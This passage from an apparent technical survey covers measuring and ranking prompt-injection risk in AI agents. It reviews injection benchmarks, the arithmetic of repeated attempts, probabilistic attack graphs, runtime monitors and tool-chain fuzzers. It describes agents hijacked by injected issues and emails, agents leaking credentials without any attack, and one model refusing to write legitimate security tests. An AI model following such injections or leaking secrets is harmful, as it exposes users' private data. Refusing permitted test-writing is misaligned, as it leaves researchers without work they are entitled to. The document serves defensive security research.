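The MCPHunt rates measure how often a secret moves during ordinary tasks with no attacker, so an auditor shouldn't enter them in a graph as the chance that an injection works. An attacker would aim for a particular secret, choose the wording and try again after a failure, all of which could raise the rate. The rate could also be lower under attack, because developers train models to be wary of instructions in web pages and emails, and this training may do little when the model copies a key as part of the user's own request. GPT-5 never leaked the file in Zhao and colleagues' injection test, while its successors GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 spread credentials in more than a tenth of ordinary tasks. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they show why a rate measured without an attacker is neither an upper nor a lower limit for the rate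 with one.

The figures are more useful for finding routes that an attack graph may leave out. The illustrative rule for the GitHub case required an injected agent before private data could become public, but MCPHunt's agents moved secrets without any injection. If one of them writes a key into a report that strangers can read, the attacker only has to open the report. An attack graph would omit this route if all its paths began with hostile text.

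### How often injections succeed

Much of the most detailed public data on prompt injection comes from Anthropic. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what developers disclose and found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 gave injection scores but did not break them down by type of agent or number of attempts. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute rates.

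Anthropic's September 2026 figures come from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security company, developed with British and American government institutes and model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
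|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards, so the products may do better.

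These rates are very low, but Gray Swan chose attacks that worked across many models. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not targeted, since models that people have attacked directly tend to do worse. An attacker who can experiment on Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often than these rates.

A measured attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By September, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, but the newer results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included the switches to an older model. An auditor who compared the two figures without checking the test would conclude that Opus 5 had become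 more than twice as vulnerable.

Safeguards around the model can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of model does. In an earlier test of a browser agent, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Without safeguards, the attacker succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to 2.0% and 1.4%.

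Small open models are much easier to hijack than leading ones. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on simulated banking tasks and hijacked the agent in 82% to 100% of cases. One common defense raised the hijacking rate for the most resistant model by about a percentage point. If a company replaces a leading model with one of these to save money, an edge in the attack graph that almost never worked may work almost every time.

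Published rates may also be poor guides to agents that must act on what they read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. A defense can score well on such tasks by ignoring instructions in tool results, but an agent that must follow a configuration file can't ignore them. The review also found that researchers had tested defenses mainly against fixed attack texts, although 14 of the 37 attack papers used automated search to find better ones.

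### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 2% per attempt, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But an average of 2% can arise in other ways. Some deployments may be more vulnerable than others because they have different instructions, tools or safeguards. Suppose that an attacker picks one deployment at random and attacks it 50 times:

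| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 2% chance on every deployment | 2% | 64% |
| One deployment in ten is vulnerable, with a 20% chance per attempt | 2% | 10% |
| The attack always works on 2% of deployments and never on the rest | 2% | 2% |

A published success rate for one attempt is consistent with all three rows, but real results seem to lie between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rates would have been about 38% with ten and over 99% with 100. Retrying greatly helped the attacker, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

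The difference between the rows matters most to an attacker who wants one particular victim. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each copy once, the attacker can expect about 20 successes, whichever row of the table applies.

An operator can learn more by repeating a test on their own deployment, but a test with no successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first row, all 50 attempts would fail about 36% of the time. The same caution applies to published results that report no successful attacks. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's browser agent resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

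### The case for edges that always work

An over-approximate attack graph still draws each edge as if the model always obeyed, because it is meant to show which attacks are possible, not how often they succeed. Even an edge with a 1% success rate belongs in the graph, since the attacker chooses when to try, can try many times, and may need only one success if the sink deletes a database or sends out a password.

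Deterministic edges also stay accurate longer than success rates. Whether an agent can read an inbox and send email depends on its configuration, which an auditor can check and which stays the same until someone edits it. A success rate goes out of date when the model, prompt or attack technique changes. If an auditor removed an edge because of the zero success rate for Opus 5's browser agent, the graph would be wrong as soon as the operator switched to a weaker model or a classifier passed the task to an older one.

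It is also very hard to prove that a model will never take a step. In MCPHunt, GPT-5.4 never spread a secret it had come across during other work, but with only 39 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to 9.0%. No practical number of tests would bring that upper limit to zero, so an analyst who deletes edges based on tests risks deleting a real one.

### The cost in false alarms

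To gain coverage, AgentFlow produces a long list of warnings without showing which attacks are more likely to succeed. So does any graph that treats every agent that reads hostile text as compromised. For GPT-5.4, such a graph would show the pathway from web pages to local storage and the one from files to documents in the same way, although credentials spread in 29 of 39 runs on the first and one of 39 on the second. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, but a graph with deterministic edges would count all 7,124 as successes.

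Closing a path usually takes something away from the user, such as a tool, a permission or the freedom to work without approving each step. A team that does this for dozens of paths will make the agent much less useful, and most of the effort may go to paths that attackers could almost never use. The team may also stop reading the warnings, as many users do with approval requests.

False alarms are easier to accept when the sink can cause severe harm and the list of paths is short. If an agent has three paths to a tool that transfers money, an auditor can look at all three and has little reason to estimate how often each would work. With several thousand paths, the auditor has to decide where to start, and with deterministic edges the paths can be ranked only by their number of steps and the harm at the end.

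## Assigning probabilities and ranking paths

An auditor who finds several thousand paths can sort them by probability as well as by length and harm. Researchers have calculated such probabilities for computer networks since at least 2005, and a few have recently tried similar methods on agents. The methods differ mainly in how they treat steps that several paths share.

### Multiplying along a path

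The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of a path's steps:

P(path) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

Multiplying the step probabilities pᵢ gives the exact probability that a path succeeds if each pᵢ is the chance that step i works once all the earlier steps have worked. But analysts usually take each pᵢ from a separate source, which amounts to assuming that the steps are independent.

*AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lockheed Martin system that scores attack sequences on a network by multiplication and treats the sequence with the highest product as the attacker's most likely choice. ATAG, from Gandhi and colleagues, also uses multiplication to calculate its scores for agents.

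A network usually offers several paths to the same goal. Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, combine them by giving each attack step e two scores. The individual score p(e) is the chance that an attacker carries out the step once its preconditions hold. The cumulative score P(e) is the chance that an attacker gets that far and succeeds. Two rules connect them:

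- If a step e needs both conditions c₁ and c₂, then P(e) = p(e) · P(c₁) · P(c₂).
- If either of two steps e₁ and e₂ can bring about a condition c, then P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) · P(e₂).

These are the AND and OR nodes of a logical attack graph with probabilities added. The researchers interpret p(e) as the fraction of attackers who can and will carry out the step. For an agent, it would also have to cover how likely the model is to comply with the attack.

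They handle loops, which ATAG's listing procedure could follow forever, by deleting a node's outgoing edges before computing its score. An attacker who returns to the same node is therefore counted only once.

### One shared step, three answers

Suppose that a malicious issue hijacks an agent with probability 0.1. The hijacked agent can then leak data by two routes. It can read a private repository and open a public pull request, or it can read the user's mailbox and send an email. Each of these four later steps works with probability 0.9. (The numbers are made up.)

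| Method | Calculation | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the best path | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 8.1% |
| Treat the two paths as independent | 1 − (1 − 0.081)² | 15.5% |
| Count the shared step once | 0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.81)²] | 9.6% |

The third answer is correct if the later steps are independent of one another once the agent is hijacked. The second can't be right, because every leak requires the hijack, which has only a 10% chance of happening. The error grows with the number of paths. With ten such paths, treating them as independent gives 57%, while the correct answer stays just under 10%. Using only the best path gives too low a figure because it ignores the other path, but here it is off by only 1.5 percentage points.

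The two rules above give 15.5% because they multiply the hijack's probability into both paths before combining them. This error doesn't arise for steps that come after two paths have merged. In the researchers' example, a network has a file server and a database server, and the attacker has three paths to full control of the database server. The only uncertain steps these paths share come after a merger, so the final score of 0.087 is correct under the researchers' assumptions.

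If a goal requires both branches instead of either one, the error makes the probability too low instead of too high. Multiplying 0.081 by 0.081 gives 0.7%, but counting the hijack once gives 6.6%. ATAG's email responder has this problem.

### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph is an attack graph whose nodes carry conditional probabilities, which lets the calculation count shared steps correctly. Each node is a condition that is either true or false. Its parents are its preconditions, and a table gives the chance that it is true for every combination of true and false parents. The probability of any complete outcome is then

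P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) traces the method's development. Liu and Man introduced Bayesian attack graphs in 2005. In 2008, Frigault and Wang showed how to fill in the conditional probability tables, but gave no procedure for computing each node's overall probability. Poolsappasit and colleagues built a fuller risk management system in 2012, but their procedure for computing these probabilities is valid only if the graph is a single chain.

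The tables take two forms. If a node needs all its parents, its probability is zero when any parent is false, and otherwise the product of the success probabilities pⱼ of the steps leading from them. If any one parent is enough, the probability is

1 − ∏ (1 − pⱼ),

where the product covers only the parents that are true.

The agent with two routes has a 0.1 chance of being hijacked. If it is hijacked, the chance of a leak is 0.964. A leak can't happen without a hijack, so the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.964, or 9.6%.

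Defenders can also update the same graph with evidence during an attack. Suppose a log records that the agent has read the private repository. In this small model the agent does so only after a hijack, so the hijack is now certain, and the probability of a leak rises to 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.81), or 98.1%. A real agent also reads private files for legitimate reasons, and the graph would need to account for that.

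Poolsappasit and colleagues let an administrator choose the probability of the attacker's starting node, while Muñoz-González and colleagues fix it at 1. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that with a starting value of 0.7, evidence of a break-in at one point also raised the probability of a break-in at another point that the attacker need not have passed through, which they consider misleading. The inference is sound if nobody knows whether an attacker exists, but the result is then an estimate of how likely an incident is, rather than how likely a path is to work if someone tries it. An auditor should decide which of the two to estimate, because success rates from attack tests can only measure the latter.

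Bayesian attack graphs still make an independence assumption. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that exploiting one flaw doesn't change the chance of exploiting another. This assumption is questionable for agents because the same model makes every decision, so text that causes it to read a private file may also cause it to send the file out. An analyst can add a node for such a common cause, but must know about it and supply its probability.

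### The cost of exact and approximate answers

Computing every node's overall probability is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all graphs. The obvious method builds a table of every combination of true and false nodes, which would take up 8,192 gigabytes for 40 nodes.

Another exact approach adds the probabilities of the paths, subtracts the probability that both paths in each pair succeed, adds the probability that all three in each group of three succeed, and so on. For the two routes to a leak, this gives 0.081 + 0.081 − 0.066, or 9.6%. The number of terms roughly doubles with each new path, so ten paths need 1,023 terms and 20 need about a million. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (Neagu, Sterian and Irofti, 2026) uses this method on simulated computers, none of which has more than three paths to a goal.

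Muñoz-González and colleagues use a junction tree, which groups related nodes and passes partial results between the groups. The time and memory needed grow exponentially with the size of the largest group, not with the size of the whole graph. On random graphs with 130 nodes and at most two parents per node, the junction tree took less than a second, while Liu and Man's method took nearly 1,000 seconds. On denser graphs, with up to four parents per node, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could handle only 80 nodes. Graphs made of loosely connected clusters are much easier, and the researchers tested some with 1,000 nodes.

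*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) uses loopy belief propagation for larger graphs. Each node repeatedly updates its estimate from its neighbors' estimates until they converge. Convergence isn't guaranteed, but it occurred in every test. A graph with 3,000 nodes took about 60 seconds on a laptop, and the time grew in proportion to the number of nodes. The root mean square error was below 0.03 in most cases.

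The researchers measured that error on graphs of 40 to 100 nodes, where they could still compute the exact answer, so the accuracy at 3,000 nodes is unknown. The error was larger in graphs where any one parent is enough (about 0.03) than in those where every node needs all its parents (about 0.01). Agents with many interchangeable tools probably resemble the first kind. An error of three percentage points matters little when a break-in has a 60% chance of success, but it could obscure the differences between injection paths that each work less than 1% of the time. A single agent with a few dozen tools may have a graph small enough to solve exactly.

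### Monte Carlo traversal

A program can also estimate the attacker's chance of reaching the goal by simulating many attacks. In each run, it randomly decides whether each edge works, using that edge's probability, and then checks whether the attacker can reach the goal. The estimate is the share of runs that succeed. A step shared by several paths needs no special treatment, because it either works or fails for all of them in a given run. For the agent with two routes, 10,000 runs would usually give an estimate within 0.6 percentage points of 9.6%. Rare attacks need more runs, since a path with a 0.01% chance would succeed about once in 10,000 runs.

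Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, use this method on computer networks, and also measure the probabilities that go into it. They start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The initial probability of an edge is

p⁽⁰⁾ = (CVSS / 10)^κ,

where the exponent κ is normally 1. HAVE then attacks the flaw repeatedly in a virtual machine and restores the machine to the same state before each attempt. If a fraction p̂ of the attempts succeed, the new probability is

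p = w · p̂ + (1 − w) · p⁽⁰⁾.

The weight w is 1 minus the width of the 95% confidence interval for p̂, so more attempts give the measurement more influence. For example, one flaw on a well-protected server had an initial probability of 0.85, but all 100 attempts failed. The interval ran from 0 to 0.037, which gave a weight of 0.963 and a new probability of 0.031.

Sammartino and Pasquini tried this on an example network with five nodes and two paths that merge before the target. Path A depended on flaws that modern memory protections largely block. Path B began with a command injection flaw, which those protections don't affect. The estimated chance of reaching the target rose from 39.8% to 89.1% after the measurements. They also varied κ from 0.5 to 2. The highest resulting estimate was 4.6 times the lowest before the measurements and 1.12 times the lowest afterward.

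The researchers call the simulation essential for this network, but they give a formula that produces the answer directly, which works because the only step the two paths share comes after they merge. The measurements contributed more to the result than the simulation did. The researchers point out that HAVE's results are lower bounds, since a better exploit might succeed where theirs failed. Injection tests would also give lower bounds, because a better injection might succeed.

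### ProbGuard

A Markov chain models a process as a set of states, where the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current one. The next two systems learn such chains from recordings of an agent at work, so their probabilities come from that agent's behavior rather than from a database.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define each state by a few yes-or-no facts that an expert picks. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs and estimates

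P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ the number of different moves from i that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 gives a small probability to moves that are possible but did not occur in the recordings. While the agent runs, ProbGuard calculates the chance that it will never reach an unsafe state. If that chance falls below a chosen threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt.

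ProbGuard guarantees that, with enough recordings, the estimated chance of staying safe is within a chosen distance ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, household tasks needed between 530 and about 100,000 recordings. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested, as they acknowledge. The guarantee also doesn't cover a bad choice of states. If the robot's next move depends on something the expert left out, more recordings won't fix the estimate.

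The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini in a simulator. These are some of the results:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warning clearly offered the best compromise, reducing unsafe runs by about two thirds while keeping 80% of the completed tasks.

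Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard predicted every violation. At a threshold of 70%, its warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but that the guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

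### SafetyDrift

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses states closer to those of an attack graph. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise, which is a form of monotonicity. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has read credentials is at the elevated level. If it then does something irreversible over the network, it reaches the violated level and can't leave it.

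If P is the table of probabilities for moving between levels, the chance of a violation within h steps from level i is the entry for i and "violated" in Pʰ, the table multiplied by itself h times. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the table from 285 runs and tested it on another 72. In all 357 runs, Claude Sonnet carried out 40 kinds of office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. The results depended heavily on the type of task:

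| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% | Under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% | Under 5% |

In the 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs.

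The comparison overstates the monitor's advantage, because the monitor knows the type of task and the judge had no figures for how often each type goes wrong. Over all 357 runs, a rule that flagged only communication and data-handling tasks, all of them from the start, would have caught 96.8% of violations with 11.7% false alarms. The Markov chain may therefore add little to knowing the type of task. Some of the violations may also not be real, since the labels mostly depend on which tools the agent used. An agent that read customer records and emailed a properly cleaned summary would still count as a violator.

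Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent eventually violates safety if it runs unsupervised forever. This follows from how they set up the states: the levels never fall and each has some chance of leading higher, so an endless run must reach the top. Real runs are finite, and those in this study averaged 8.3 steps.

A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Using the two previous levels raised the accuracy of predicting the next level from 75.3% to 81.6%, but did not change the monitor's detection or false alarm rates.

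### What researchers have applied to agents

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift predict unsafe behavior from previously observed runs, but they don't search for paths an attacker could use. Neither set of tests included an attacker, who would try to make rare transitions common. A transition between the states "mild" and "violated" also doesn't identify the tools involved. An auditor could use these predictions to decide when to interrupt an agent, but not to rank the tool chains in an attack graph.

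| System | Method | Source of the probabilities | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG | Products | Success rates from attack tests | Agents |
| Lockheed Martin's system | Products | Threat scores for software flaws | Networks |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues' graphs | Bayesian attack graph | Severity scores | Networks |
| HAVE | Monte Carlo | Severity scores and repeated attacks | Networks |
| ProbGuard | Markov chain | Recorded runs | A household agent and a driving system |
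| SafetyDrift | Markov chain | Recorded runs | Office and technical agents |

A published Bayesian attack graph with probabilities measured on an AI agent is hard to find, though one may exist. ATAG and the Datalog-based system in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* come close, although ATAG miscounts shared steps.

### Where the numbers come from

Many network models divide a CVSS score by ten and use the result as the probability that an attack will succeed, although the score measures how severe a flaw is. Neagu and colleagues admit that the practice is "not ideal" and use it only for simulations. Muñoz-González and colleagues prefer the part of the score that rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, but they used the whole score in their 2016 experiments because the distribution of that part was hard to get.

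HAVE's measurements show how far off such numbers can be. A flaw in sudo, a program that gives users administrator rights, has a score of 7.8. Sammartino and Pasquini's attack on it worked in all 50 attempts on a machine without memory protections and in none of 100 attempts on a machine with Ubuntu's default protections. No single probability could be right for both machines. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System does estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, but its estimates aren't specific to a particular machine.

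Agents have no equally established severity score, so analysts use attack success rates from tests on other models and tasks. Unlike a severity score, these rates measure how often attacks succeed, but an auditor's agent will rarely match the test conditions.

Checking such probabilities means testing whether they are well calibrated, for example whether events with a predicted chance of 10% happen about 10% of the time. This test requires many predictions with known outcomes, and false alarm rates can't replace it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe ProbGuard's estimates as well calibrated and give a collision risk of 47.15% for one driving state, but they report warning times and alarm rates rather than how often cars in that state crashed. Sammartino and Pasquini call 89% the true risk of their example network, but they report no attacks on the whole network that could confirm it.

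### Ranking without probabilities

Some methods rank parts of a graph using only its structure. The simplest measures are the length of the shortest path, the number of paths, and the average path length. These are easy to compute, but they don't account for how difficult each step is. For example, ranking shorter paths first would put a two-step path whose steps each succeed 10% of the time above a four-step path whose steps each succeed 90% of the time, even though the two-step path succeeds 1% of the time and the four-step path 66%.

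Mehta, Bartzis and colleagues (2006), in *Ranking Attack Graphs*, adapted PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank imagines a person who follows links at random and now and then jumps to a random page. With N pages, the rank of page i is

r(i) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ r(j)/k(j),

where the sum covers the pages j that link to i, k(j) is the number of links on page j, and d is the chance of following a link instead of jumping. In an attack graph, the pages become states of the system and the links become attack steps. A state ranks highly if many routes lead to it, especially from other highly ranked states. In its basic form the method needs no success rates, because it treats all the links on a page as equally likely.

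In *Identifying Critical Attack Assets in Dependency Attack Graphs*, Sawilla and Ou generalized PageRank for graphs of single conditions. If the edges run from a goal back to its preconditions, as in MulVAL's graphs, a highly ranked condition should be one that many attacks depend on.

These methods suit network graphs that are too large for people to read, but they have two weaknesses for agents. PageRank models someone clicking at random, whereas an attacker chooses steps on purpose. Basic PageRank also gives every tool the same rank if the analyst has drawn an edge from each tool to every other tool, so it can only help once someone has removed the implausible edges.

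### When the order survives wrong numbers

Muñoz-González and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that exact values matter less than relative ones, because administrators use them to set priorities. This is reasonable, but their experiments measured the error in each probability, not whether the order changed. Whether a ranking survives depends on the kind of error:

- **An error in a step that every path shares** changes all the paths by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If every path starts with the same malicious issue hijacking the same agent, the auditor doesn't need to know the hijack rate to rank them. Comparing paths that start from an issue with paths that start from an email does require both rates.
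- **The same proportional error in every step** favors short or long paths. A two-step path with steps at 0.5 has a 25% chance, and a three-step path with steps at 0.7 has 34%. If all the true probabilities are half as large, the chances are 6.3% and 4.3%, and the order flips.
- **A wrong exponent**, such as HAVE's κ, doesn't affect the order of single paths, because it raises every product to the same power. It can change the order of goals that several paths reach. A goal with one path at 0.5 ranks just below a goal with two independent paths at 0.3 (51%), but squaring the three numbers gives 25% and 17%.

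Two paths can be compared without estimating probabilities if one requires every step of the other plus additional steps. The longer path can't be more likely to succeed.

Herttuainen and colleagues compared CVSS with a Lockheed Martin score that considers which flaws attackers are known to exploit, using a model of the Ukrainian power grid that hackers attacked in 2015. Both scores ranked the same three machines highest when the researchers combined probability with potential damage, and they differed mainly on machines far from the attacker's entry point. The researchers explain that machines near the entry point rank highly because an attack is more likely to reach them. They also combined all the flaws in a program into one probability, which is close to 1 for a program with many flaws under either score. The agreement may therefore be due more to the network's layout than to the quality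 of the scores.

In HAVE's example, the measurements reversed the ranking of two paths. Based on severity scores, path A had a 75% chance of reaching the point where the paths merge, and path B had a 54% chance. After the measurements, the chances were 1.3% for path A and 95% for path B. The severity scores were too high for one kind of flaw and too low for another, so the errors didn't cancel. An administrator who trusted the original ranking would have started with path A, which almost never worked.

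## Testing reported paths and closing them

The ranking of Sammartino and Pasquini's two paths reversed after the researchers attacked the machines. An untested ranking of paths through an agent can be just as wrong. Tests differ in what they can prove, and an owner who confuses them may spend money fixing paths that never worked or leave a working one open.

### Levels of evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
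|---|---|---|
| The graph permits the path | The description of the system contains every connection the path needs | Whether the description is right and the tools behave as described |
| The tools carry out the path when a tester calls them directly | The calls have the predicted effect, at least in the test environment | Whether a model would make these calls, and how hostile text would reach it |
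| The agent carries out the path after reading hostile content | This model, with these instructions and tools, can take the path | How often it would, and what another model would do |

AgentFlow's warnings show only that a graph permits a path. SCAN-MCP's analysts called the tools themselves, and Invariant Labs got an agent to leak private files after it read an issue. When an attack succeeds with the agent, it also shows that the path exists and that the tools on it work as the attack requires.

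Failed tests are harder to interpret than successful ones. If a tester calls the tools directly and a call fails, the tester can usually find the reason, such as a missing permission, and the path stays closed as long as that reason holds. If an agent ignores an injected instruction, the reason may be the wording, the model's training or chance, none of which keeps the path closed as reliably as a missing permission.

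### ChainFuzzer

*ChainFuzzer* describes a system that extracts chains of tools from an agent's code and then tests whether the agent will run them. The system first looks for tools whose input can influence a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then works backward from each one to tools that could supply that input, directly or through a file or database record.

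A language model then writes a request that should make the agent call the tools in the right order. ChainFuzzer runs the agent, compares its calls with the intended chain, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. Finally, it introduces a test input and records a flaw only if it observes the predicted effect.

The researchers tried this on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools, using GPT-4o. It took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens.

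| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools with a dangerous operation that input can reach | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains the agent followed reliably | 2,213 |
| Confirmed flaws | 365 |
| Confirmed flaws that need more than one tool | 302 |

All but one of the applications had at least one confirmed flaw. The researchers also read the code behind ten chains from each application. They judged 714 of the 740 links correct (96%), but only 183 of the 200 chains (92%), because one wrong link makes the whole chain wrong. These figures measure whether data passes between the tools, not whether an attacker can exploit that flow.

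The agent completed a correct chain in 27% of runs with the initial request and in 95% with the revised request. The failures came from causes such as missing preconditions and wrong arguments, so a tester who stopped after the first request would have learned little about the path.

A further experiment shows even more clearly that a test can fail when the flaw is real. The researchers took 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed and made five attempts at each with the same plain test input. Only 91 of the 500 attempts worked (18.2%). When they varied the form of the input, 443 worked (88.6%). The comparison favors the varied inputs, since ChainFuzzer had used such variations to find the flaws. Without the variations, the whole search would have confirmed 132 flaws instead of 365.

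Nobody knows how many flaws ChainFuzzer missed. Most of its executable chains did not lead to a separate confirmed flaw. Some probably duplicate other chains or end in a tool with adequate checks, but some may contain flaws that the tests failed to trigger. The researchers note that a test can also fail because the test environment blocks outgoing requests or lacks a credential. The real deployment may allow those requests and have the credential.

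The confirmed flaws are somewhat weaker evidence than the strongest in the table. The test input came from the user in 225 of them. In the other 140, it came from outside content or shared storage, which is closer to indirect prompt injection, but the agent still followed the chain because ChainFuzzer's request led it there. These 140 cases show that hostile data can travel along a chain the user starts, but not that a hostile web page could start the chain by itself, as the issue did in the GitHub case.

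### VIPER-MCP

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested single tools instead of chains, but on a much larger scale. It searches the source code of MCP servers for data flows from a tool's arguments to a dangerous operation with no adequate check in between. It covers three kinds of flaw: running unintended commands, sending requests to attacker-chosen addresses, and reaching files outside the permitted folder.

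A second pass identifies the tool that contains each flow, because the agent must choose that tool for the flaw to matter. VIPER-MCP then sends requests to an agent connected to the server and checks whether the test value reaches the dangerous operation. It revises the requests based on how far the previous ones got. The process took about 15 minutes per server on average, mostly to write, run and score the test requests.

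In 39,884 repositories, the system confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, each with a complete run in which the agent called the tool and the effect occurred. Sun and colleagues also compared it with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them:

| System | False alarms on sound servers | Flawed servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
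| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

The absence of false alarms is expected, because the system reports only effects it has observed. The miss rate may be too low, because the test set probably includes flaws that VIPER-MCP itself discovered. Other people had already reported flaws in 63 of the 130 flawed servers. That leaves 67, which is also the number of VIPER-MCP's discoveries that have received an identifier in the public catalog of software flaws. If the test set does include those discoveries, and the system found all of them again, it missed ten of the other 63, or about 16%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that the system doesn't yet cover, such as SQL injection.

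They also tested the same flawed servers with different models as the agent and as the tester, which wrote and scored the test requests. Changing the agent's model altered the number of servers with a confirmed flaw by at most ten. Changing the tester's model had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4-mini confirmed flaws in 83 to 88 servers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed them in 0 to 2 because it refused to write the tests. An auditor who used Haiku as the tester and looked only at the count would have concluded that nearly all 130 servers were safe.

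The agent's model mattered much more in Zhao and colleagues' test of injected text than in VIPER-MCP's tests. Two models never leaked the file, and two others usually did. One likely reason for the difference is that VIPER-MCP's requests can reach the agent as ordinary user requests, which models are more likely to follow than instructions in a web page. VIPER-MCP's results are therefore weak evidence of whether an injection would work.

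VIPER-MCP also ignores tools that are dangerous by design, such as a tool for running commands. It would have reported nothing in the GitHub case, where every tool worked as intended. Its findings are most useful for checking the last step of a path that an attack graph has identified.

### Choosing what to cut

An owner with several confirmed paths can often block them all with fewer changes than there are paths. Suppose an agent has these four (they are made up):

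| Path | Reads hostile text in | Reads private data in | Sends it out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue | Repository | Pull request |
| 2 | Issue | Repository | Email |
| 3 | Web page | Repository | Email |
| 4 | Web page | Customer database | Email |

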